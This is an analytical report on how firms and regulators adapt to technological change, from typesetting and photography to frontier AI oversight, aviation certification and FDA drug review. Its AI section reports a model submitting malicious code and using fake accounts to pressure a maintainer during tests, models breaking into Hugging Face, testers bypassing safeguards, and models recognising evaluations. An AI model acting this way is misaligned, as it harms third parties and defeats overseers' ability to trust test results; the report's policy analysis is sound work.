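Typesetting machines arrange text for printing. In 1886 Ottmar Mergenthaler invented one that had a keyboard and cast type from liquid metal. Mergenthaler Linotype, Intertype and Monotype dominated the business for about sixty years. A photographic process began to replace hot metal in 1949, followed by digital machines with cathode ray tubes a decade later and laser typesetters in 1976. Mergenthaler Linotype remained a dominant firm for much of this time, although each change made some of its technical skills obsolete.

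Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied technology and competition in the typesetting industry from 1886 to 1990. She attributes the fortunes of incumbents and newcomers to how their investment, technical capabilities and specialised complementary assets interacted. Complementary assets are things other than the core technology that keep an organisation valuable, such as a sales network or a trusted brand. They protected incumbents from much of the damage that new technology did to their skills. Tripsas warns that looking only at investment or only at technical capabilities would have led to misleading conclusions.

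Gans identifies fonts as the crucial asset. A newspaper's appearance depended on its typeface, and the old hot-metal firms owned the popular ones. A publisher that wanted Helvetica had to get it from Mergenthaler, even though the company's only legal protection was a trademark on the name. Until typesetting became fully digital, fonts were also difficult to sell separately from the machines that set them, so customers who wanted Helvetica had a reason to wait for Mergenthaler's next machine.

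Intertype and Monotype also owned fonts, so fonts alone cannot explain why Mergenthaler did better. In Gans's account, Mergenthaler used the time its fonts gave it to work out the new architecture, and eventually sold a demonstrably better machine. It left the hardware business only much later, when digital typesetting allowed it to earn its revenue from fonts alone.

Kodak's move into copiers shows how a technically capable firm can struggle without such assets. When Kodak demonstrated a plain-paper copier in 1975, Xerox's executives were surprised, partly because they had expected IBM, with its computer experience, to be the first to put a microprocessor in a copier. But *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) describes how hard Kodak found it to match Xerox's scale. Kodak had learned the technology, but Xerox already had the factories, sales force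 and customers.

### Polaroid's film, and what Kodak tried

Polaroid, which made instant cameras, had people who understood digital imaging and wanted to pursue it. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses the company to examine how managers' beliefs affect an organisation's ability to adapt. Earlier research on skills and routines had neglected this question.

Polaroid's senior managers believed in the razor-and-blade model, in which a company sells the razor cheaply and earns its profit on the blades. Polaroid's blades were film, which a digital camera doesn't need, so by this reasoning digital cameras were a poor business however well they worked. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, the digital group saw digital cameras as the future of photography, but the senior managers overruled it. The group had to turn to a digital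 X-ray machine, which flopped, and Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001.

Managers at Polaroid and Mergenthaler both relied on an asset other than their core technology. Mergenthaler's fonts kept their value when the machines changed, but Polaroid's film did not. An incumbent with complementary assets therefore still needs managers who correctly judge which of those assets customers will continue to want, and a long record of success with an asset can make that judgement worse.

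Fujifilm faced the same problem and survived. It began research on digital technologies in 1975 and had prototypes in the early 1980s, when most of its sales still came from film, photographic paper and chemicals. From 1978 it described itself as an "audio-visual information recording company". Gans, following Tripsas, argues that this broader identity made it easier for managers to consider products that did not depend on selling film. They could plan an expensive electronic radiography machine, for instance, without feeling that they had broken the rules of their own business. Fujifilm also applied its knowledge of chemicals to display screens.

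This explanation is vulnerable to hindsight bias. People remember a new corporate description as far-sighted when the company prospers and forget it when the company fails. Kodak is a useful check because it tried many of the same things and still went bankrupt in 2012. In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova (2023) used internal documents, organisation charts and executives' speeches to trace the company's decisions over the half-century before its bankruptcy. She found limited evidence of inertia. Kodak spent heavily on research, sold several digital products, supported start-ups and bought firms with promising imaging technologies.

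Gans, by contrast, groups Kodak with Polaroid as companies whose internal conflicts kept them from accepting a business without film's high margins. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can invest heavily in a new field and still be unwilling to accept its lower profits. Vinokurova and Kapoor raise this possibility when they question how well renewal can work if a company demands high performance from highly uncertain new ventures. Either way, Kodak's history shows that incumbents can fail even when they try to adapt.

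### Why an organisation can't simply buy knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, offer a more general explanation of why some organisations learn faster than others. They argue that an organisation's absorptive capacity, which is its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, depends largely on what it already knows.

Their argument begins with individuals. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they better understood the concepts the two languages share. New knowledge is easier to remember and use when it connects to something familiar, so expertise usually grows in small steps, and learning is hardest in a field unlike anything the learner has studied.

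An organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' knowledge. Many organisations rely on a few gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues. This works only if the colleagues have enough background to understand the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal think that when technology is changing quickly and nobody knows where a new finding will matter, it is safer to expose a wide range of staff to outside knowledge than to depend on one gatekeeper.

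Companies acquire much of this capacity as a by-product of their own research. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new knowledge from that field again, a condition that Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. One reason is that its staff no longer understand the early signs that a technology is becoming important, so they see no need to return to it. The other is that learning is cumulative, so a company that starts late has to spend more to reach the same level. Cohen and Levinthal cite Reich's worry that the chemical company Monsanto might never be able to get back in after it gave up one method of making silicon.

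Lockout also limits the value of outside advice. Much of what consultants know becomes useful only when somebody combines it with knowledge of the company's own needs, procedures and contacts. That takes staff who are competent in the field and have worked at the company for some time. Without them, managers have little basis for deciding which consultant is right when two disagree, or even for asking the right question. Cohen and Levinthal observe that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to recognize its value.

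Kasper does not fit this pattern. It had never stopped working on aligners, and its engineers' existing knowledge led them to misjudge Canon's machine. Cohen and Levinthal allow for such cases, warning that a group whose members all share the same specialised knowledge communicates well internally but may become closed to outside ideas. An organisation therefore needs some people whose knowledge is close to the new field and others whose backgrounds differ, with enough in common to understand one another.

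### Four routes to new expertise

An established firm that lacks expertise can set up a separate unit, hire people, buy another company or form an alliance. The table gives one example of each.

| Route | Company | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit | Kodak, in digital imaging | More than 20 years, from the 1980s to 2012 | Several digital products, then bankruptcy |
| Hiring | Mergenthaler, in photographic typesetting | 10 years to its first machine | A better machine and a long-lasting position |
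| Acquisition | Kodak, in medicines | 3 years from its first drug ventures in 1985 to buying Sterling Drug | Ownership of a drug company, but no lasting renewal of Kodak |
| Alliance | Intertype, with Kodak and other partners | Less than Mergenthaler's 10 years | First to market, with a modified version of its old machine |

These are single cases, and the times do not all measure the same thing. Buying a company, for example, takes less time than learning to use its expertise.

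Researchers disagree most about whether a company should develop new technology in a separate unit. Chandy and Tellis favour separate units because their staff have no old sales to protect or old routines to follow. Their example is Hattori-Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, which sold the first quartz watch in 1969 after holding an internal technology contest. Gans thinks separate units often fail later, when the company tries to bring the new technology into its main operations. Polaroid kept its digital unit apart from the main research division, while Fujifilm integrated its own, which gave the digital staff more standing and reduced conflict. Both views can be right, since a separate unit can invent a product without changing how the rest of the company works, but its independence becomes an obstacle if the main business has to change.

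Hiring eventually worked at Mergenthaler, but it was slow. The company's first attempt at a new machine failed. It then recruited people who knew the new technology, put them in close contact with an experienced team, and had them design both the machine and its production process. The delay is consistent with research cited by Cohen and Levinthal, which found that new technical staff take considerable time to become integrated, especially in product and process development.

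Kodak prepared for its acquisition with small steps. In 1985 it announced a joint research institute with the drug company ICN and agreed to buy a tenth of Elan, an Irish firm with a drug delivery system. In 1986 it bought a stake in the biotechnology firm Cytogen. By January 1988 it was offering $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, and its managers mainly wanted to move quickly so that nobody could outbid them. Kodak wanted to be among the twenty largest drug companies by 2000. The purchase gave it laboratories and staff at once, but added so much debt that the main rating agencies downgraded Kodak's bonds. Gans adds that few companies are good at integrating the firms they buy.

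Intertype's alliance was the faster way into photographic typesetting, but it produced the weaker machine. The company attached its partners' technology to its existing design and left the connections between the parts largely unchanged. Kasper had made the same mistake with its proximity aligner. A partner can supply a missing component, but Intertype still had to work out for itself how it changed the rest of the machine.

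### Which conditions best predict adaptation?

The best-supported condition for adaptation is owning an asset that keeps its value after the technology changes. Besides the evidence from typesetting, data from several industries over 26 years show that strong research improved incumbents' later performance more when they could sell the new technology through specialised assets. Where a new technology also replaces assets such as manufacturing, distribution and sales, Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) conclude that incumbents do best to cooperate with one another against the newcomers.

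Investing in the new field before it becomes urgent is also a useful sign, because outsiders can observe it before the outcome is known. Fujifilm studied digital technology for years before needing it. But Kodak and Polaroid also invested early, so early investment may be necessary but far from sufficient.

The evidence for putting new experts beside experienced staff comes mainly from Canon and Mergenthaler, two firms that survived and whose success researchers explained afterwards. GCA provides some further support, because it divided its engineers by component and this left it unable to respond to Nikon. New experts also need authority. Polaroid's digital specialists had the right answer but could not overrule the managers who believed in film.

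The hardest condition to assess in advance is whether senior managers will give up a belief that has served them well. Polaroid's managers could cite decades of profit from film as evidence that they were right, and Mergenthaler's could have done the same with fonts, though only Mergenthaler's managers would have been correct.

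## Does the theory apply to regulators, and is frontier AI this kind of change?

Kasper, Canon and Kodak were companies that sold products. Henderson and Clark's theory applies to a regulator only if the regulator also comes to depend on routines shaped by an earlier technology. This seems likely. An agency that approves products may have one office that reads technical files, another that inspects factories and a third that collects accident reports, and its staff learn which details usually mean trouble. These habits are information filters, and a change in the technology could make them misleading without anyone in the agency noticing. In other respects, regulators are very different from firms.

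### How a regulator differs from a firm

A company that misjudges a new technology loses sales and may close, as Kasper did, but a regulator that makes the same mistake usually keeps its powers, budget and staff. Its legal powers are complementary assets that, like Mergenthaler's fonts, stay valuable when the technology changes, so it has time to learn. But it also gets less warning. Kasper's managers could see their sales falling, even though they blamed their customers, whereas poor oversight may have no visible effect until there is an accident. A year without accidents could be due to luck rather than good oversight.

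When Kasper failed to master proximity printing, chipmakers bought from Canon instead. Companies and the public can't switch to a better regulator. In the EU, for example, only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's obligations on the makers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission doesn't learn, legislators have to give the job to another body, either new or existing.

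Kasper could not make Canon's designers explain their machine, but a regulator often has that power. Under the AI Act, most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and provide it on request. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning risk specific to the most advanced models, its developer must also test it and report serious incidents. Officials still need to know what to request and how to interpret the answer. Cohen and Levinthal argued that companies gain much of that ability through their own research, but a regulator that builds no AI systems has to spend money specifically to acquire it.

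Kasper's assumptions about aligners were hard to find because they were implicit. Legislators often write a regulator's assumptions into law, where they are easy to find but hard to change. The EU's legislators tried to allow for this in the AI Act, which directs the Commission to amend the thresholds for systemic risk when technical developments make it necessary (European Commission, *Article 51*). Yet in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The article described a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. Some of the rigidity is deliberate, because companies need to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

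### Is checking easier than building?

People often argue that a regulator needs much less expertise than a firm because checking is easier than building. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a particular 600-digit number is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer by multiplying. An overseer of frontier AI doesn't need a vast dataset or the skill to train a model. British testers got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours without having built the model.

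The argument works best for claims that a single demonstration can settle. If a tester gets a model to write a working exploit, the model can write exploits, however its makers trained it. But many of the most important safety claims are that a model cannot do something. These are much harder to check, because the tester would have to rule out every prompt, tool and amount of computing that might bring out the ability.

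Checking the prime numbers is also easy because the answer comes in a form anyone can verify. A trained model comes as billions of numbers, with no explanation of how they produce its behaviour. Overseers could ask developers to supply the explanation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a developer might have to submit a structured case that a planned training run is acceptably safe, much as the builders and operators of nuclear power plants do. This would move work from the overseer to the developer, but it would also let the developer choose the evidence, which is how information capture begins.

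Checking a model can cost less than building it and still be more than an overseer can afford. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that sharply rising computing costs were straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models, and that some were getting far less time with each model before its release.

An overseer can therefore do without much of a developer's component knowledge, such as how to write efficient training software, but it needs more of the developer's architectural knowledge. A tester must understand how the model, its tools, its safeguards and the computing power available to it affect one another to judge whether a failed test means anything.

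### Four assumptions behind older checks

Frontier AI's place in Henderson and Clark's table depends on whose product is changing. An overseer's product is a system of checks, made up of requirements, documents, tests, judgements and penalties. The ideas behind these parts have changed little, but the links between them rested on four assumptions: that a product has a fixed specification, that it has a stated purpose, that tests reflect how it behaves in use, and that risk begins when it goes on sale.

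The fixed specification is gone, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it.

A company that builds a medical product on a general-purpose model still has to say what the product is for, and an inspector can test it against that purpose. But the underlying model has no such purpose. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that it is not feasible to list precisely the abilities that make a model general-purpose, but it excludes from that category models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, however much computing went into training them.

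Risk can now begin well before a sale. In two cases in July 2026, a check at the point of sale would have come too late. During cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm. In the other case, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety test.

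The AI Act partly preserves the older assumption, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The gap may be narrower than it looks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis which found that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. But the paper adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's obligations should apply while a model is running.

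The assumption that tests reflect behaviour in use has weakened for two reasons. Testers may give a model too little computing power to show what it can do, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

This evidence suggests that frontier AI is a radical change in some respects and an architectural one in others. Agencies that had never evaluated a general-purpose model lacked a whole skill, much as a fan maker lacks the skill to build a compressor. But several of the more recent difficulties, such as those with rules based on training compute, arise because familiar parts now fit together differently.

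### Training compute as an information filter

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a written information filter, because it directs officials' attention to models above the threshold and away from those below it.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission generally treats the model as general-purpose |
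| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, which brings duties to test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from attack |
| California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110, since revoked | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer had to report to the federal government |

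For the kind of language model that was standard when legislators chose these figures, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text that it processes. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Regulators liked the measure because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Belfield adds that people can estimate training compute before training begins, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Belfield also notes that a high threshold spares smaller companies, because only a few companies can afford such large training runs.

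Belfield says this reasoning depends on AI progress continuing to come largely from more computing power. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if, for example, better algorithms made computing power less important.

Developers can now greatly improve a model without adding much to its training compute. The EU and California compute totals are cumulative, so they include training that the developer does after pre-training, but they measure the amount of that training, not its effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared models fresh from pre-training with the best results that further training had achieved at the same level of compute. The pre-trained models were already close to those results on tests of knowledge but far below them on reasoning and following instructions. According to *A Theory of Inference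 Compute Scaling* (2025), training a model to reason at length can take very little compute and still improve its performance significantly.

Another company may do the later training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 33 times the amount that suggests a model is general-purpose. A modification that uses much less compute could still matter a great deal.

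The thresholds also leave out the computing a model does while answering, such as when it tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Ansari gives a hypothetical example, not based on measurements of real models, in which an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more computing while answering. The second model would be at a tenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Legislators can't fix this simply by adding the two kinds of computing together, because the amount used while answering varies by user and request.

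The EU threshold also catches models that may not need close attention. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU figure. According to Bertuzzi, by April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Officials could soon face a long list of models where the threshold once picked out a handful, and it would still miss a smaller model that does its reasoning when it is used.

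Training compute is still informative. *Prescriptive Scaling* also found that the best performance attainable after further training rose fairly consistently with compute. Ansari therefore regards thresholds as a useful first screen but not a complete system of oversight. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. That safeguard works only if someone with enough expertise is studying models below the threshold.

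The parts are familiar: chips, a trained model and the answers it produces. How much each stage contributes to the result has changed, which fits the definition of an architectural innovation well. But the Commission's officials have not made Kasper's mistake. In their guidelines, they openly call training compute "an imperfect proxy" and say that the approach may change.

### How a small test budget hides ability

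The way testers measure agents is a closer parallel to Kasper's error of trusting a check that used to work. An agent uses tokens to plan, carry out steps and check its work, and testers usually limit how many it can use. If it runs out before solving a task, they record a failure.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports tests in which researchers raised that limit in stages. About 8 per cent of the narrowly defined cyber tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. No model could complete The Last Ones, a longer cyber exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

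AISI also estimated the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has an 80 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On the narrow cyber tasks, the estimate for the best models was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours when the same models had 50 million. Recent progress also looked faster with the larger budget, as the trend for models released over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper.

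A small token budget distorts the results because longer tasks need more tokens. Based on cyber and software tasks, AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in cybersecurity those may be the ones that matter most. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A larger budget seems to help most when the agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

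In an earlier experiment, AISI had found that newer models gained more from a large token budget than older ones did. A limit that was adequate for one generation of models could therefore become too low for the next on the same test. Kasper's habit of blaming its customers' processing had gone out of date in the same way. AISI did better than Kasper because it had already noted that its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens might understate what models could do, then tested that suspicion and published the result.

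Fixing the problem costs money. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A poorly funded overseer could know what was wrong with its tests but be unable to afford better ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers of older products rarely had to worry that the product would detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did so because engineers had programmed them to, but a frontier model can do so without being programmed to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, describes its recent tests. In one of them, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model reliably behaves as intended. The figure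 comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is being tested or changing its behaviour. In its own audit, Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour, connecting awareness of a test to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size, or of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

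It is hard to guess whether a model will behave better or worse in testing than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that all six models it examined did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects that someone is watching. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The models seem to have been responding to what they thought the testers wanted. Testers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that every model behaves, say, a tenth worse in real use.

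Even experts with access to the same models can disagree about what a good result means. After the incident in AISI's tests, both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it might not if it came from awareness of being evaluated.

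### Is the delay in recognising the change or in rebuilding?

Henderson and Clark expect recognition to be slow mainly when the parts of a new technology look familiar. If frontier AI is plainly radical, governments should have recognised quickly that they lacked the necessary skills. Some did, including Britain, which founded its institute, AISI, in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has been evaluating frontier systems since November 2023. On this reading, the delay comes from building the missing expertise.

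AISI's researchers have since published work that supports this view. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI systems was likely to become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. Like GCA with Nikon, these researchers recognised the problem early, but recognising it did not give them a solution.

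The EU threshold also fits this reading. Despite the calls for an update, the figure was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. Caution about changing the rules and the lack of an easily measured substitute are more plausible explanations than ignorance of the problem.

Low test budgets are the best counterexample. The testers had the right skills, and the tasks looked the same as before, but a failure no longer meant what it used to. Even an overseer fully staffed with AI experts could make this mistake, and might make it again when developers next change how they build or use models.

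The early founding of AISI is also weak evidence about incumbents, because AISI was new and had no older technology to unlearn. Its creation shows that ministers saw a gap, but not that product-safety regulators or certification firms had reconsidered their own checks. Polaroid similarly had a digital group that never changed the minds of the managers above it.

The rival reading is therefore right about the arrival of general-purpose models, which governments noticed within a few years at most, but it is less convincing about the smaller changes since then. Those changes require overseers to keep questioning tests and thresholds they have only recently learned to use, and money and recruitment alone won't ensure that they do.

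## How did earlier regulators cope with technology they did not understand?

Investigators and scholars have closely studied some of regulators' earlier attempts to catch up with unfamiliar technology. In the United States, aviation officials missed how new software would affect the rest of a familiar aircraft. Drug reviewers understood their work but were too few to keep up with it. Offshore inspectors fell behind as drilling moved into deep water, and car-safety investigators had to borrow engineers from NASA. These cases show roughly how long an agency takes to build the expertise it lacks.

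### Aviation and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Like most aviation authorities, it relies on delegation, which means letting the regulated firm or a third party do part of the checking. A unit of Boeing employees approves many items on the FAA's behalf, which gives the agency access to more experts than it employs.

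In June 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an aircraft that dated from 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, and Boeing designed a software function called MCAS to make the plane handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The FAA (2021) later listed several safety issues, including that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could reset and repeat its command.

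The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, then asked an international panel to examine how the agency had certified the flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in October 2019. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. They had about five months and spent two weeks of it on the compliance documents that Boeing held.

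The panel found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft. The rule requires assessing each changed part and the areas it affects, but lets the rest of the aircraft keep its earlier approval. The panel judged that this was effective for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects, how new systems worked with old ones, or how pilots would respond. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the rule was an information filter that directed attention to components and away from the links between them.

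MCAS passed certification after a series of failures. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds, which made a relatively mild function much more aggressive. Boeing did not update some of the certification documents to match. The documents also described MCAS in fragments, so nobody evaluated it as a complete function. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need did not fully know about the function. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would react immediately to heavy forces on the controls, but the crews in both accidents did not respond as expected.

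PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded more narrowly that the FAA was not sufficiently aware of MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had to both certify aircraft and supervise the Boeing engineers who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, probably with too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX. The agency also had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. More engineers alone might not have been enough, since Boeing had not told the FAA everything, but experienced engineers would have been more likely to notice what was missing.

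The panel did not object to delegating a large share of the work, provided that the regulator stays closely involved, but it heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The House committee's majority staff was harsher, blaming Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, together with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The Democratic majority wrote that report, but its criticism of the FAA is consistent with the technical panel's findings a year earlier.

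The FAA set up an advisory board of independent experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing for the redesign of MCAS, and let the MAX fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. Since this fault was in manufacturing rather than design, the FAA responded by sending more inspectors into the factories. A month later, an expert review required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's delegated engineers still had reason to fear retaliation. Almost five years after the second crash, the aircraft had been redesigned and the FAA had stronger legal powers, but it had not fully solved the problem of supervising a company that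 does much of its own checking.

### Medicines and the fees that paid for reviewers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. By 1992 it had a large backlog of applications, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* describes growing concern in Congress about patients who were waiting for new treatments. FDA scientists already knew how to judge a clinical trial, so the main problem was that the agency had too few reviewers. The shortage was also unusually easy to see, because drug companies and patient groups knew which decisions were late and complained about them.

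Congress responded by letting the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their medicines, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. The FDA hired nearly 600 reviewers under the first five-year programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could collect the fees only if it kept up its own spending on reviews, adjusted for inflation, so the fees could not simply replace public money. The figures below come from *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. "Priority" medicines are those the FDA expects to be a significant advance on existing treatments.

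| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing medicines, full-time equivalent | 1,277 in 1992 | 2,346 in 2000 |
| Staff in the rest of the FDA | 7,736 in 1992 | 6,571 in 2000 |
| Share of review spending paid by fees | 7% in 1993 | Nearly 50% in 2001 |
| Median approval time, standard medicines | 27 months in 1993 | 14 months in 2001 |
| Median approval time, priority medicines | 21 months in 1993 | 6 months in 2001 |
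| Standard applications approved in the first round of review | 54% in 1998 | 37% in 2001 |

The FDA added more than a thousand people to its drug reviews in eight years, but its total staff fell slightly, from 9,013 to 8,917. This was partly because Congress did not fully fund pay rises, and the agency cut jobs elsewhere to cover the shortfall. It inspected medical device makers less often and stopped routinely inspecting those that made lower-risk products.

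More staff brought faster reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every additional 100 staff. Review speed depended much more on the amount of funding than on whether it came from companies or taxpayers. Their estimate cannot hold for very large expansions, since a thousand extra staff would have cut review times by 33 months, more than the median approval time in 1993.

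The FDA could also meet a deadline without approving the drug, by sending the company a letter that listed the remaining problems. The application then went through another round of review. Both the agency and the industry acknowledged that applications were going through more rounds so that the FDA could meet its deadlines. For standard medicines with an active ingredient new to the American market, the median approval time rose again, from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2001.

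The 1997 renewal of the fee law gave FDA reviewers more work and less time to do it. The goal for reviewing most standard applications fell from 12 months to 10 over the following years, and the FDA agreed to meet companies more often while they were still developing a drug. In 2001 its staff responded to 1,471 meeting requests from industry and had 101 new drug applications to review. Officials told GAO that the workload was driving reviewers to leave and to skip training. In most of the scientific occupations involved, staff left the FDA at higher rates than their counterparts left other federal health agencies. An agency can lose expertise this way even while its staff numbers are rising.

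Researchers have argued for years about whether the deadlines made medicines less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues compared medicines that the FDA had approved just before a deadline with those it had approved at other times. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported corrected figures, which Carpenter issued after the FDA pointed out errors. Of 88 medicines approved just before a deadline, 15 per cent later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or the strongest type of warning on the label, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 medicines, so reclassifying a few warnings could change the result noticeably.

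*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. It found that decisions clustered just before deadlines and that medicines approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. It suggests that reviewers short of time may rush the last stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks, even when the decision to approve the medicine is sound.

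Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors and that the data contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an institutional interest in the answer, but he was also well placed to find mistakes in data about the agency's decisions. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) describes approvals bunching at the ends of months and years in many countries, although no specific policy sets those dates, and proposes re-reviewing some of the medicines approved in these busy periods. Regulators may therefore rush some decisions at the end of a period even without a formal deadline. The evidence gives good reason to worry about rushed decisions but does not establish how much harm the fee programme's deadlines caused.

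Withdrawals from the market are just as hard to interpret. GAO found that the share of newly approved medicines later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10 per cent in the eight years before the law to 3.47 per cent in the eight years after it. Over shorter periods the increase was much larger, from 1.56 per cent of medicines approved between 1993 and 1996 to 5.34 per cent of those approved between 1997 and 2000. The FDA replied that there were too few withdrawals for the shorter comparison to mean much. Whatever the true trend, the fees had paid mostly for checks before approval and much less for monitoring afterwards. The agency could not spend them on a wider range of safety work after approval until the law was renewed in 2002, ten years after it was first passed.

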